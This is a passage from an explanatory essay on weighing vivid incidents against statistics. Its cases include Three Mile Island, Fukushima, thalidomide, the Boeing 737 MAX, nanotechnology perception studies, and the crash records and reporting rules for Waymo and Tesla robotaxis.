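It is harder to say whether nuclear accidents have misled the public. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, a valve stuck open, and misleading instrument readings led the operators to cut back the emergency cooling. About half the reactor's core melted, but the radiation released was unlikely to kill anyone. At Fukushima in Japan in 2011, a tsunami knocked out the cooling and three reactors melted down. The Japanese government has attributed one cancer death to the radiation, while local authorities attribute about 2,300 deaths to the evacuation and its aftermath.

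Supporters of nuclear power compare it with other sources by deaths per terawatt-hour, the electricity that about 150,000 Europeans use in a year. Our World in Data's estimates include both accidents and air pollution:

| Source of electricity | Deaths per terawatt-hour |
|---|---|
| Coal | 24.6 |
| Oil | 18.4 |
| Gas | 2.8 |
| Hydropower | 1.3 |
| Wind | 0.04 |
| Nuclear | 0.03 |
| Solar | 0.02 |

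The nuclear figure includes the deaths from Fukushima's evacuation and 433 from the 1986 Chernobyl disaster. Critics object that Chernobyl's radiation may eventually kill far more people, as many as 60,000 by some estimates. Using that number would raise the nuclear figure more than 20 times, to about 0.64, which is still less than a quarter of the figure for gas.

Other objections are harder to answer by using a different death toll. Deaths per terawatt-hour don't include the more than 150,000 people who had to leave their homes around Fukushima, or the land that nobody can use for decades. The average depends heavily on a few disasters, so another one could change it a lot. Wind and solar have similar death rates to nuclear power, so the measure gives no safety reason to prefer nuclear.

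The effects of closing reactors depend on what replaces them, just as the effects of Americans giving up flying depended on how they traveled instead. Germany shut eight of its 17 reactors within months of Fukushima and the last three in 2023. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that the closures led to about 1,100 additional deaths a year, mostly because coal plants ran more and polluted the air. In the United States, the effect of Three Mile Island is hard to separate from that of rising costs, which had already led utilities to cancel reactors.

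Both accidents revealed real faults. A similar valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio 18 months before Three Mile Island, and the operators there had made a similar mistake, but the warning never reached Three Mile Island's operators. Fukushima's owner had calculated in 2008 that a tsunami could reach more than 15 metres at the site, but had not built defences against one. People were therefore right to conclude that companies were running reactors less safely than they claimed, but wrong if they concluded that coal would be safer.

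### Thalidomide

The German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide in October 1957 as an over-the-counter sleeping pill. Mice and rats had tolerated very large doses, so the company called it completely safe and even recommended it for morning sickness (Rodríguez-Pérez and Rape, 2018, *Unlocking a dark past*).

On 16 December 1961 the *Lancet* published a three-paragraph letter from William McBride, an Australian obstetrician (reproduced in UNSW Embryology's *William McBride*, 2016). McBride wrote that almost 20% of the babies born to women who had taken thalidomide had multiple severe abnormalities, and asked whether other doctors had seen the same. He did not say how many births he had observed.

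By then the German paediatrician Widukind Lenz had much stronger evidence. Lenz found that 41 of 46 mothers of babies with missing or shortened limbs had taken thalidomide early in pregnancy, according to Sydney University Press. Even if half of all pregnant women had been taking the drug, the chance of finding at least 41 users among 46 mothers would have been about 1 in 45 million. A mother may be more likely to remember a drug if she is looking for an explanation, but faulty memory can't explain why cases were concentrated in countries that had approved the drug. West Germany had thousands of cases and Canada had more than 150, while East Germany had none and the United States almost none, neither having approved it.

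General statistics on birth defects could easily have missed the harm thalidomide caused. Lenz and Knapp (1962), in *Die Thalidomid-Embryopathie*, reported that the new malformations affected 0.17% of newborns in Hamburg, while other kinds had not become more common. If about 2% of babies had some serious malformation before, the drug would have raised the total by less than a tenth. The James Lind Library's *Thalidomide an unanticipated adverse effect* explains that doctors noticed because missing limbs were so rare and so visible. If thalidomide had caused more miscarriages, which are common, it might have stayed on sale much longer.

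The British distributor had withdrawn thalidomide two weeks before McBride's letter appeared. The drug may have harmed nearly 10,000 babies worldwide. Nobody knew how at the time, and researchers did not identify the main protein it binds to until 2010. Work published in 2018 suggests that thalidomide makes human cells destroy a different protein that limbs need to grow, and that the animal tests were reassuring because the rodent version of this protein resists the effect.

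### How often are doctors' reports right?

McBride's later career shows that one correct warning doesn't make the next one reliable. In 1981 he claimed that Debendox, another drug for morning sickness, also caused birth defects. He had falsified data, and other research has found no such link.

In *Validity of anecdotal reports of suspected adverse drug reactions*, Venning (1982) re-examined 52 first reports of suspected drug reactions that four leading medical journals had published in 1963, to see how many were correct. Five came from deliberate investigations, all of which had reasonably established that the drug was the cause. The other 47 were essentially anecdotes, but 14 of them described kinds of reaction for which Venning thought false alarms were unlikely.

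Most reports of suspected drug reactions are never properly tested. Loke, Mattishent and Navaneetharaja (2024), in *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021*, looked for follow-up studies of 56 suspected reactions that other researchers had found by searching databases of reports. They found no study that confirmed any of the reactions, and one that found no link. In earlier work on 63 published case reports, they found that 52 had not been evaluated in detail after almost six years, and that controlled studies had supported only three.

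These numbers show that the thalidomide warning is a poor guide to the average report. It became famous because it was correct and the harm was terrible, while hundreds of forgotten reports may have been coincidences. Nobody had checked most of the reports, though, so the numbers don't show that most were false.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Commercial aviation had an excellent safety record when Boeing's 737 MAX entered service in 2017. No one died in a large passenger jet crash anywhere that year. On 29 October 2018 a MAX flown by Indonesia's Lion Air crashed shortly after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in a similar way, killing 157.

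Both crashes involved MCAS, software that could push the plane's nose down automatically. It relied on one sensor at a time, and in both cases that sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high. The software pushed the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so the Lion Air crew did not know it existed.

Aviation's overall record could not have revealed this fault. Airlines made roughly 40 million flights a year, so two more crashes would raise a year's rate by only 0.05 per million flights. But the MAX had made only about half a million flights, so its rate was about 4 per million. If its true rate had been 0.2 per million, a rough figure for modern jets, it would have had about a 10% chance of at least one crash in that many flights, and about a 0.5% chance of two or more. The 0.5% figure slightly exaggerates the evidence,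 because some aircraft model will occasionally crash twice by chance, but the two crashes also had the same unusual cause, which is further evidence of a fault.

Investigators already had good reason to worry after the first Boeing 737 MAX crash. The Lion Air plane's flight recorder showed the software counteracting the pilots' inputs, and a different crew had survived the same fault on the same plane the day before. The Federal Aviation Administration, the American regulator, estimated that without a fix the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. It still let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came less than five months after the first.

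China grounded the MAX the day after the Ethiopian crash. The FAA at first said it had no basis for grounding the plane, but did so on 13 March after satellite data showed that the two planes that crashed had flown in similar ways. The MAX stayed grounded in the United States for 20 months, until Boeing had changed MCAS to compare two sensors. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its employees had deceived the FAA about the system.

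Travellers who refused to board a Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 were right, even though flying in general remained very safe. They could avoid the plane's fault by switching to another kind of plane, though any who drove instead probably took a bigger risk.

### Nanotechnology, a technology without a famous accident

People can disagree about a technology's risks even without an incident to argue about. In December 2006, most Americans knew almost nothing about nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules. Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2008) asked 1,862 Americans whether its benefits outweighed its risks in *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, later published as *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2008).

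About 1,500 participants read only a two-sentence definition. The other 350 or so also read one paragraph on possible benefits, such as stronger materials and better treatments for disease, and one on possible risks, such as harm from inhaling tiny particles. The researchers had also measured everyone's values. *Hierarchical individualists* favour established authority and free markets, while *egalitarian communitarians* favour equality and collective responsibility. Answers ranged from 1 (risks greatly outweigh benefits) to 4 (benefits greatly outweigh risks):

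| | Definition only | With balanced information |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 |
| All participants | 2.66 | 2.65 |

The information left the overall average almost unchanged but moved the two groups in opposite directions. Kahan and colleagues concluded that people fit new information about risk to their values. The change was modest, about a third of a point on a four-point scale, and it came from comparing different people, so it doesn't show that any individual changed their mind.

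The experiment also casts doubt on the idea that people will accept a technology once they know more about it. Among participants who had read only the definition, 81% of those already familiar with nanotechnology thought its benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 47% of the rest. But those familiar with it also worried less about mad cow disease, private gun ownership and the internet, and knowing about nanotechnology is very unlikely to have caused that. They had probably learned about it because they already liked new technology.

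In a second experiment, summarised in *Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication* (Kahan and Rejeski, 2009), people tended to side with whichever fictional expert seemed to share their values. Participants' opinions moved closer together when each side of the debate had experts with a mixture of values.

Nobody could say which participants were right, because the text they read noted that research on the risks was not yet conclusive.

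### What separates a warning from a false alarm?

| | Did people know how it could cause harm? | Did the same failure recur? | Was there one shared cause? | Would the data available at the time have shown the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flying after September 2001 | Yes | Four planes in one day, then no similar attack | Yes, a coordinated plot | Only if attacks had continued |
| MMR and autism | Only a theory | Similar stories, as coincidence would produce | None found | Yes, once researchers used the registers |
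| Nuclear accidents | Yes | Yes, but with different causes | Partly | Deaths in the short term, but hardly any later cancers |
| Thalidomide | No | Yes, in a very rare form | Yes, one drug | No |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Yes, soon after the first crash | Yes | Yes, MCAS | Only if someone separated the MAX from other planes |

A plausible mechanism is a poor guide to whether a single case will mislead the public. People understood how hijackers could crash a plane, but flying was still safer than driving. Doctors were right that thalidomide damaged limbs, even though nobody yet understood how. Knowing the mechanism is more useful for predicting when harm will recur, as it was for the Boeing 737 MAX once investigators had found the fault.

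Several similar cases are better evidence than one, but only if coincidence would not produce the same pattern. Hundreds of parents could truthfully report that signs of autism appeared after a vaccination, because the signs often first appear at the age when children are vaccinated. A few babies born with missing limbs were much stronger evidence because doctors rarely saw such births. A shared cause adds to the evidence because it suggests who else is in danger, such as other women taking the same drug or passengers on other planes with the same software.

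The most important question, which Enoch and colleagues asked about courtroom evidence, is whether the reassuring data would have looked different if the alarm had been justified. If the MMR vaccine had caused many cases of autism, the Danish registers would have shown more diagnoses among vaccinated children. Thalidomide's good reputation rested on animal tests that could not detect the harm, and aviation's average safety record would have looked excellent whether or not one new aircraft model had a fault. When nobody has collected suitable data, a few careful reports may be the best evidence available.

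Waymo's injury figures pass this test for city streets but not for freeways, which they exclude. Its cars' failures at closed freeway lanes are therefore more like those of the 737 MAX.

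## What helps people weigh incidents and statistics better?

Hamill and colleagues found that warning people that a case is unusual does little good. Changing how people see the numbers has worked better, but researchers have tested this mostly in medicine.

### Pictographs, frequencies and matching stories

Fagerlin, Wang and Ubel (2005), in *Reducing the influence of anecdotal reasoning on people's health care decisions*, asked prospective jurors in Philadelphia and travellers at Detroit's airport to imagine having angina, chest pain caused by poor blood flow to the heart. Participants chose between bypass surgery, which cured 75% of patients, and balloon angioplasty, which cured 50%.

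Participants also read accounts by hypothetical patients. For some people, the mix of successes and failures matched the cure rates, and for others it didn't. Some saw the cure rates only in words, while others also took a quiz about them and saw a *pictograph*, a picture that uses rows of small symbols to show how many patients out of 100 each treatment cures. These are the shares who chose bypass surgery in the first experiment:

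| | Stories matched the cure rates | Stories did not match |
|---|---|---|
| Cure rates in words only | 41% | 20% |
| With pictograph and quiz | 38% | 44% |

When people read the cure rates only in words, misleading stories halved the share who chose surgery. When they also had the pictograph and quiz, the stories made no significant difference. Among people whose stories matched the cure rates, the share choosing surgery hardly changed, so the pictograph didn't simply make surgery more attractive.

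A second experiment suggests that the pictograph was responsible. It raised the share choosing surgery from 27% to 40%, while the quiz had no effect (27% with it and 28% without). Fagerlin and colleagues give a P value below 0.001 for the pictograph, but their test statistic corresponds to about 0.01, so the evidence is weaker than the published P value implies.

Slides from the National Academies show that the misleading stories in this research had a large effect even though the written version included the phrase "75 out of 100 people". People often recommend using counts like this instead of percentages.

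Counts are more useful when people have to combine several probabilities. *Natural frequencies* are counts that keep track of the whole group, as in "of 100 crashes, the witness would name the rival company in 26, and be right in 8 of those". McDowell and Jacobs (2017) pooled experiments on problems of this kind, many of them about medical tests, and found that about 24% of people solved them when given natural frequencies, compared with 4% when given probabilities. Most people still got the answer wrong, and the experiments didn't test whether natural frequencies reduce the influence of a vivid story.

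Pictographs might also work less well for crashes than for angina. A picture of 75 cured patients looks very different from a picture of 50. But by the IIHS rates, if 1,000 people each travelled 1,000 miles, human drivers would have about four police-reportable crashes and Waymo's cars about one. A grid of 1,000 symbols with four shaded looks almost the same as a grid with one shaded. The grids would accurately show how small both risks are for one passenger, but they would hide a difference that matters to a city. Showing 100 human crashes beside 32 Waymo crashes over the same distance would make the difference obvious, but readers wouldn't see how rare crashes are.

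Editors could instead choose stories that match the statistics. By the IIHS rates, an article that describes one Waymo crash would also have to describe three crashes by human drivers. Reporters are more likely to interview one happy passenger and one frightened one, which seems fair but suggests that good and bad rides are equally common. The misleading stories in the angina experiment presumably had this fault, since the slides call them "balanced". Matching is hard to do well, though, because whoever picks the three human crashes can choose dull ones or horrifying ones.

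### Does safety information change minds about self-driving cars?

In the experiment closest to a real news story, Wong (2019), in *Who Has The Right of Way, Autonomous Vehicles or Drivers?*, gave 600 drivers in Britain and Hong Kong an invented report of a self-driving car killing a pedestrian. One version described the victim and the crash in detail and ended with a brief sentence about falling accident numbers. The other described the car's equipment and gave figures for the accidents and deaths that such cars had prevented.

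Readers of the statistical version rated self-driving cars as slightly safer, at 2.90 out of 5 compared with 2.72. Which version people read explained about 1% of the variation in their ratings, and both averages were below the middle of the scale. The statistical version also left out the victim's story, so the small difference may have come from that omission rather than from the statistics. Wong invented the statistics, and real ones from a known source might have had a larger or smaller effect.

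More recent studies have mostly given people facts about the cars, not crash data. For *Knowledge as a key determinant of public support for autonomous vehicles*, Tan, Liu and colleagues (2024) had 808 Chinese adults read definitions, a history of self-driving cars and information about the relevant laws. They concluded that learning more may increase support. But they compared the same people before and after reading, apparently without a control group, and participants could easily have guessed which way their answers were supposed to change.

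The same research gives reason to doubt that knowing the facts has much effect on support for self-driving cars. In a survey of 915 people, scores on a test about the cars explained less than 1% of the variation in support. How much people *thought* they knew explained about 10%, perhaps because people who like the cars feel that they understand them.

Washington State University's *Trust, more than knowledge, critical for acceptance of fully autonomous vehicles* (2024) reports a survey of 323 American adults that found no significant relationship between what people knew about self-driving cars and how risky they thought the cars were, unless their trust in the cars was taken into account. J.D. Power found that the share of Americans who could correctly define full automation rose from 43% to 58% in two years, while its index of trust stayed at 39 out of 100, according to Tarantas News'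 *Self-driving cars are clearer than ever, but Americans still won't get in*. Neither result shows that crash data would fail to persuade people, because they can know what a driverless car is without knowing how often it crashes.

Describing a benefit can appear to work much better. In *Advancing Transportation Equity and Safety Through Autonomous Vehicles*, 26.4% of American adults supported the cars at first, but 49.7% did after reading about their use by older people, and 54.3% did after reading about passengers with impaired vision. These people had learned nothing about safety, and they may have answered a different question the second time, since someone can support driverless rides for blind people without wanting the cars everywhere.

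A better test would give real crash rates to a random half of the participants and nothing to the rest. *Risk Perception of Autonomous Driving*, an experiment registered in 2024, similarly compared a control group with two groups who read different information about the cars' risks. In *Understanding Attitudes toward Autonomous Vehicle in Tort Liability*, Cho and colleagues (2026) had 6,200 people in South Korea judge crashes and varied whether the self-driving car was better than a human at avoiding accidents or only as good. Their results should show whether people blame a car less when they know it is safer.

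Correcting drivers' inflated opinions of themselves, which Shariff and colleagues tried, did not clearly lower the standard they set for the cars.

### Rewriting a crash headline

Reporters can include the relevant statistics when they cover an incident without playing the incident down. When InsideEVs' *How America Feels About Robotaxis* described the child hit in Santa Monica in January 2026, it mentioned that Waymo's cars had been in other crashes, "including fatal ones". That is true, but any large fleet would eventually be in fatal crashes, however safe it was.

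A typical headline for such a crash is "Waymo robotaxi hits child near school". A more informative version, with a short summary below it, might be:

> **Waymo robotaxi hits child near Santa Monica school, causing minor injuries**
>
> Waymo's driverless cars had one police-reportable collision with a pedestrian in 50 million miles on city streets from 2021 to 2024. Human drivers in the same areas would have had about four. One collision is too few to show whether Waymo's cars or human drivers are safer for pedestrians, and the figures are not broken out for streets near schools.

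The words "minor injuries" come first because many readers will otherwise imagine something worse. The 50 million miles are the denominator, which readers need to judge whether one collision is a high or low number.

*Rise of the machines* puts the human rate at 0.084 collisions with pedestrians per million miles, or 4.2 over Waymo's distance. The comparison is fair only if both counts leave out trivial contact. The federal records for all companies included 39 incidents in which a car and a pedestrian touched, but the researchers judged 33 of them too minor for a reasonable person to report.

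Waymo's rate was 76% below the human rate, but the uncertainty is large. The 95% confidence interval runs from 97% below the human rate to 69% above it. Editors can probably report this range without losing much of their readers' trust in the figures. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) found in a series of experiments, one on the BBC News website, that giving a numerical range reduced trust in a figure only slightly.

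The last clause keeps readers from assuming that an average over all city streets shows how the cars behave around schools, which is what parents want to know. A reporter could also use Waymo's own figures, which are newer and cover more than five times as many miles, but would then need to say that the company compiled them.

### What companies must report

Reporters can only add a denominator, such as miles driven, if someone publishes one. NHTSA's Standing General Order, the federal rule on crash reports, doesn't require companies to do so. It covers any crash in which the automation was on within 30 seconds of the impact. Under the original version, companies had to report serious crashes, such as those involving a death, an airbag deployment, a tow or a trip to hospital, and any crash involving a pedestrian or cyclist. They also had to report almost any other contact, however slight.

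NHTSA raised the property-damage thresholds for reporting on 16 June 2025, bringing them closer to those for human drivers. Researchers should now have fewer trivial reports to discard. But anyone who compares counts from before and after the change could mistake the effect of the new rule for safer driving. If companies had reported only the incidents that IIHS judged police-reportable or possibly so, the count for 2021–2024 would have been 159 instead of 736.

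The counts still aren't equivalent to police data. IIHS points out that companies have stronger reasons than ordinary drivers to report every qualifying crash, because breaking the rule could harm their business. Their cars also carry expensive sensors, so even a light bump can exceed the damage threshold.

Higher thresholds also have a drawback. NHTSA created the order mainly to find defects, and a series of harmless scrapes can reveal a fault before it injures someone. Neither version would cover incidents in which a car enters a closed freeway lane but hits nothing.

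The IIHS researchers say that reading crash narratives by hand is unsustainable as fleets grow. They want NHTSA to run the reports like its other national crash databases, and recommend several changes:

- Companies should report their mileage by month and place, with driverless and supervised miles listed separately.
- NHTSA should mark the most complete report of each crash, so that researchers don't count it twice.
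- Companies should not be able to redact an entire narrative.
- Reports should use standard codes for damage and the same injury scale as the police.
- Reports should state who or what was driving immediately before the impact.

The requirement to report mileage would help most. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) notes that researchers and some members of Congress have long complained about the lack of mileage data.

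Companies have reasons to resist sharing safety data. Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 employees of self-driving car companies for *My Precious Crash Data* and found that they regarded safety knowledge as a competitive advantage rather than a public good. Detailed records of crashes and near misses are expensive to prepare and can reveal how a company improves its software. Sandhaus and colleagues suggest sharing simulations of dangerous road situations, which would let competitors learn from a crash without seeing the software that handled it. The concern about revealing software is a poor argument against publishing mileage, which shows the size of a service but almost nothing about how its cars work.

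### Does openness make people more trusting?

In a June 2026 poll of people in Austin, Dallas and Houston, between 80% and 83% wanted self-driving car companies to report all collisions to the government, according to FOX 4's *Poll* (2026). Only 36% in Austin, 25% in Dallas and 22% in Houston considered the cars safe. The poll doesn't show how reporting would affect trust.

Waymo's experience offers little evidence that publishing data reduces public worry. The company publishes far more than its competitors, yet YouGov found about as much worry about driverless cars in May 2026 as in late 2024. However, most people have probably never seen Waymo's data, and opinion might have been worse without it.

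The best evidence comes from research on vaccines. Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021) gave Americans and Danes different descriptions of a COVID-19 vaccine. Descriptions that were open about its drawbacks made people less willing to take it but increased their trust in health authorities. Vague, reassuring descriptions did not make people more willing, and they reduced trust. If the same is true of robotaxis, a company that publishes its failures may lose some passengers at first but be more credible when it reports good results.

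*Does Trust Even Matter?* (2025) reports behavioural evidence that the trust people express in self-driving cars may not match their decisions to use them. The case for mandatory reporting doesn't depend on increasing trust, because good data should make people trust a company's cars less if those cars are dangerous.

### Four checks for the reader

People who can't wait for better headlines or new rules can still check a claim themselves:

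1. **Ask what you would have heard if the opposite were true.** If a company would have announced good results and kept quiet about bad ones, its announcement is weak evidence.
2. **Find the denominator.** As Abraham and colleagues explain, a count of incidents mixes together how dangerous the cars are, how much people use them and how readily people report problems.
3. **Reverse the result.** Imagine that the same study or video had supported the other side, and ask whether you would still find it convincing.
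4. **Say in advance what would change your mind.** It is harder to move the threshold after telling someone where it is.

The third check has the most direct experimental support. Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston (1984) gave students with strong views about the death penalty two studies, one suggesting that executions deter murder and the other suggesting that they don't. Students who received no instructions about how to judge the studies thought the one they agreed with was better conducted, and their views became more extreme. Telling students to be objective and unbiased made little difference. But neither effect appeared when students were told to ask themselves whether they would have judged each study the same way if it had produced the opposite result.

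This suggests that people who read unfairly usually think they are being fair already, so they need a specific procedure more than encouragement.

Later experiments supported a broader version of this technique. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) asked German car experts to value a used car after hearing someone suggest a high or low price. The suggested price influenced them less if they first had to think of arguments against it. But Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002) found that the technique can backfire. People who had to list ten ways an event could have turned out differently became more convinced that the actual outcome had been inevitable, apparently because they struggled to think of that many. Such effects have often failed to replicate, but looking for one or two good counterarguments seems safer than looking for ten.

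Some evidence supports the fourth check as well. Uhlmann and Cohen (2005) found that people choosing a police chief tended to treat whatever qualifications the male candidate had as the important ones. When they had to commit to their criteria before learning the candidates' sex, the bias disappeared.

None of these experiments involved self-driving cars, but when Hemesath and Tepe gave people crash tables with neutral labels, attitudes to AI no longer affected their answers. Readers can therefore ask a friend to hide the labels, then decide what the numbers show before learning which side they support.

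The main weakness of all these techniques is that people used them because experimenters told them to. In an argument, the people who most need to imagine the result reversed are the least willing to do it.

### A critic's claim: "nine times higher"

Internet Info Agency's *Tesla Robotaxi Crash Rate Nine Times Higher Than Human Drivers* (2026) reports that Tesla's robotaxis had nine low-speed collisions in about 500,000 miles up to November 2025, or one every 55,000 miles. It gives the rate for human drivers as one crash every 500,000 miles.

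If the opposite were true, the federal records would have listed few or no collisions, because companies must report them either way. The count is therefore useful evidence, although a website would have been less likely to write about an uneventful record.

The denominator is approximate, but the comparison is a bigger problem. One crash per 500,000 miles is close to the national rate of police-reported crashes, not the rate at which vehicles are involved in them. By the IIHS rate, human drivers would have been in about two police-reported crashes over Tesla's distance, which reduces "nine times" to about four and a half.

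The police would also never have heard about some of Tesla's nine collisions if humans had been driving. If only 22% were serious enough to report to the police, as IIHS found for other companies up to 2024, two would count and Tesla's rate would be about the same as the human rate. The true share is probably higher, because the thresholds for companies to report collisions had risen by the time of Tesla's. So Tesla's rate could be anywhere from about equal to the human rate to more than four times as high, even before allowing for chance.

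Each car had a human on board who was ready to intervene. Omitting this favours Tesla, because the cars might have crashed more often without that person.

One way to check our reasoning is to reverse the result. Suppose Tesla had driven 500,000 miles without a collision and called its cars safer than people. Critics would surely object that the distance was short, that a human was supervising and that nobody had checked the mileage. They would be right about the distance, since human drivers would have about a 13% chance of the same clean record. It is much harder to attribute nine collisions to luck when we would expect two, so critics can consistently take that result more seriously. But the objections about supervision and mileage apply to both results.

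Critics and supporters could agree in advance on what would change their minds. Human drivers would be in about 20 police-reportable crashes over five million miles. Critics could promise to stop claiming that Tesla's cars are worse than human drivers if the cars had 20 or fewer such crashes in their next five million miles without a supervisor, and supporters could promise to accept that claim if the cars had more than 40. Nobody could check the result unless Tesla published its mileage and stopped redacting its crash narratives.

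### A company's claim: "95% fewer serious crashes"

Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) repeats Waymo's claim in its headline. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, so if its cars were in more serious crashes, not fewer, it might have stopped. But it could not legally have hidden the crashes, and people would have noticed the missing mileage figures. Waymo can also choose which result to emphasise, and the 95% figure is among the most impressive on its website.

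The denominator is large, but Waymo's cars had only about three serious crashes, compared with the 58 its benchmark predicted. Given chance variation, a count of three is compatible with a reduction of anywhere between 85% and 99%. If three more crashes turned out to be serious, the estimated reduction would fall from about 95% to 90%.

Imagining the opposite result can help people weigh statistics. If Waymo's cars had been in 58 serious crashes when human drivers would have been in three, supporters would ask who compiled the numbers and whether the human drivers had faced the same conditions. Gizmodo's *Maybe We Should Pump the Brakes* raises both objections to Waymo's favourable results. The IIHS study partly answers the first, because it made its own comparison and found 81% fewer injury crashes, but the second still applies to freeways and snow.

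*Saying in advance what would change one's mind* is hardest for people who are already sure. Supporters could agree to withdraw their safety claim for any new city or type of road where an independent count found no improvement. Critics need a threshold too. Tech Brew's *The robotaxi trust problem* quotes David Zipper of the MIT Mobility Initiative, who wrote that we don't yet know whether a robotaxi trip is more likely to end in a crash than "an equivalent one driven by a human". Asking for equivalent trips is reasonable if Zipper can say which differences between trips matter and how closely researchers must match them. Otherwise some difference will always remain, and no number of miles could prove him wrong.
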